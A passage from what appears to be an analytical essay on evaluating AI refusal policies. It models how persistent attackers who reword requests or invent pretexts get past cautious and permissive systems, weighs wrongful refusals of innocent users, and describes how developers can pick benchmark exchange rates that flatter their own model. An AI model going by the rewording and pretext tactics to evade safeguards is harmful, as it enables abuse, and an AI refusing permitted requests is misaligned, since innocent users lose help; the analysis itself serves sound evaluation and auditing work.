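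Attackers can also reword a request and try again, as o3's two responses to the firework question show, or invent a respectable reason for asking. The table assumes 100 attackers, who each make a number of independent attempts and stop when they succeed, and 9,900 innocent people, who each ask once.

| Attempts per attacker | Successful attackers, cautious system | Successful attackers, permissive system | Break-even λ |
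|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| 20 | 46 | almost 100 | 16 |
| 100 | 95 | 100 | 187 |

If attackers are moderately persistent, nearly all of them get past the permissive system, which strengthens the case for the cautious one. That case weakens if they are extremely persistent, because the cautious system then stops hardly any of them and still refuses 990 innocent people. Real attempts aren't independent, and an operator can block accounts that keep trying. Even so, a miss rate per prompt can be a poor guide. For severe harms, a tester should measure how many determined attackers succeed, and an operator should re-estimate the base rate after changing the policy.

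### Developers who choose the rate

A developer who publishes an exchange rate can choose one that makes its own model look best. Six of the eight entries in ManagerBench rank first at some rate. Setting a separate rate for each category gives developers even more ways to do this. On the hard prompts in Health-ORSC-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro refuses far less than Claude Haiku 4.5 on biological and chemical harm, and far more on misinformation and mental abuse. Either company could put its model ahead by giving more weight to a category that favors it, and could defend the weight as a judgment about severity.

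Vickers and colleagues say a model should be best across a range of preferences, which makes it harder to win by picking one convenient exchange rate. With several categories of harm, the winner would have to stay ahead across a range of rates for each category, and few systems will. A stronger protection is to have someone other than the developer set the rates before the tests, as NIST does for speaker recognition.

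An outsider can also compare a developer's stated rate with its conduct. Suppose a company announces a λ of 1,000 but leaves its filter at a cut-off where blocking slightly more would prevent one harmful answer for every 20 wrongful refusals. Its real rate is below 20. An auditor can check this at the company's actual cut-off using the filter's scores on labelled requests and an estimate of the base rate.
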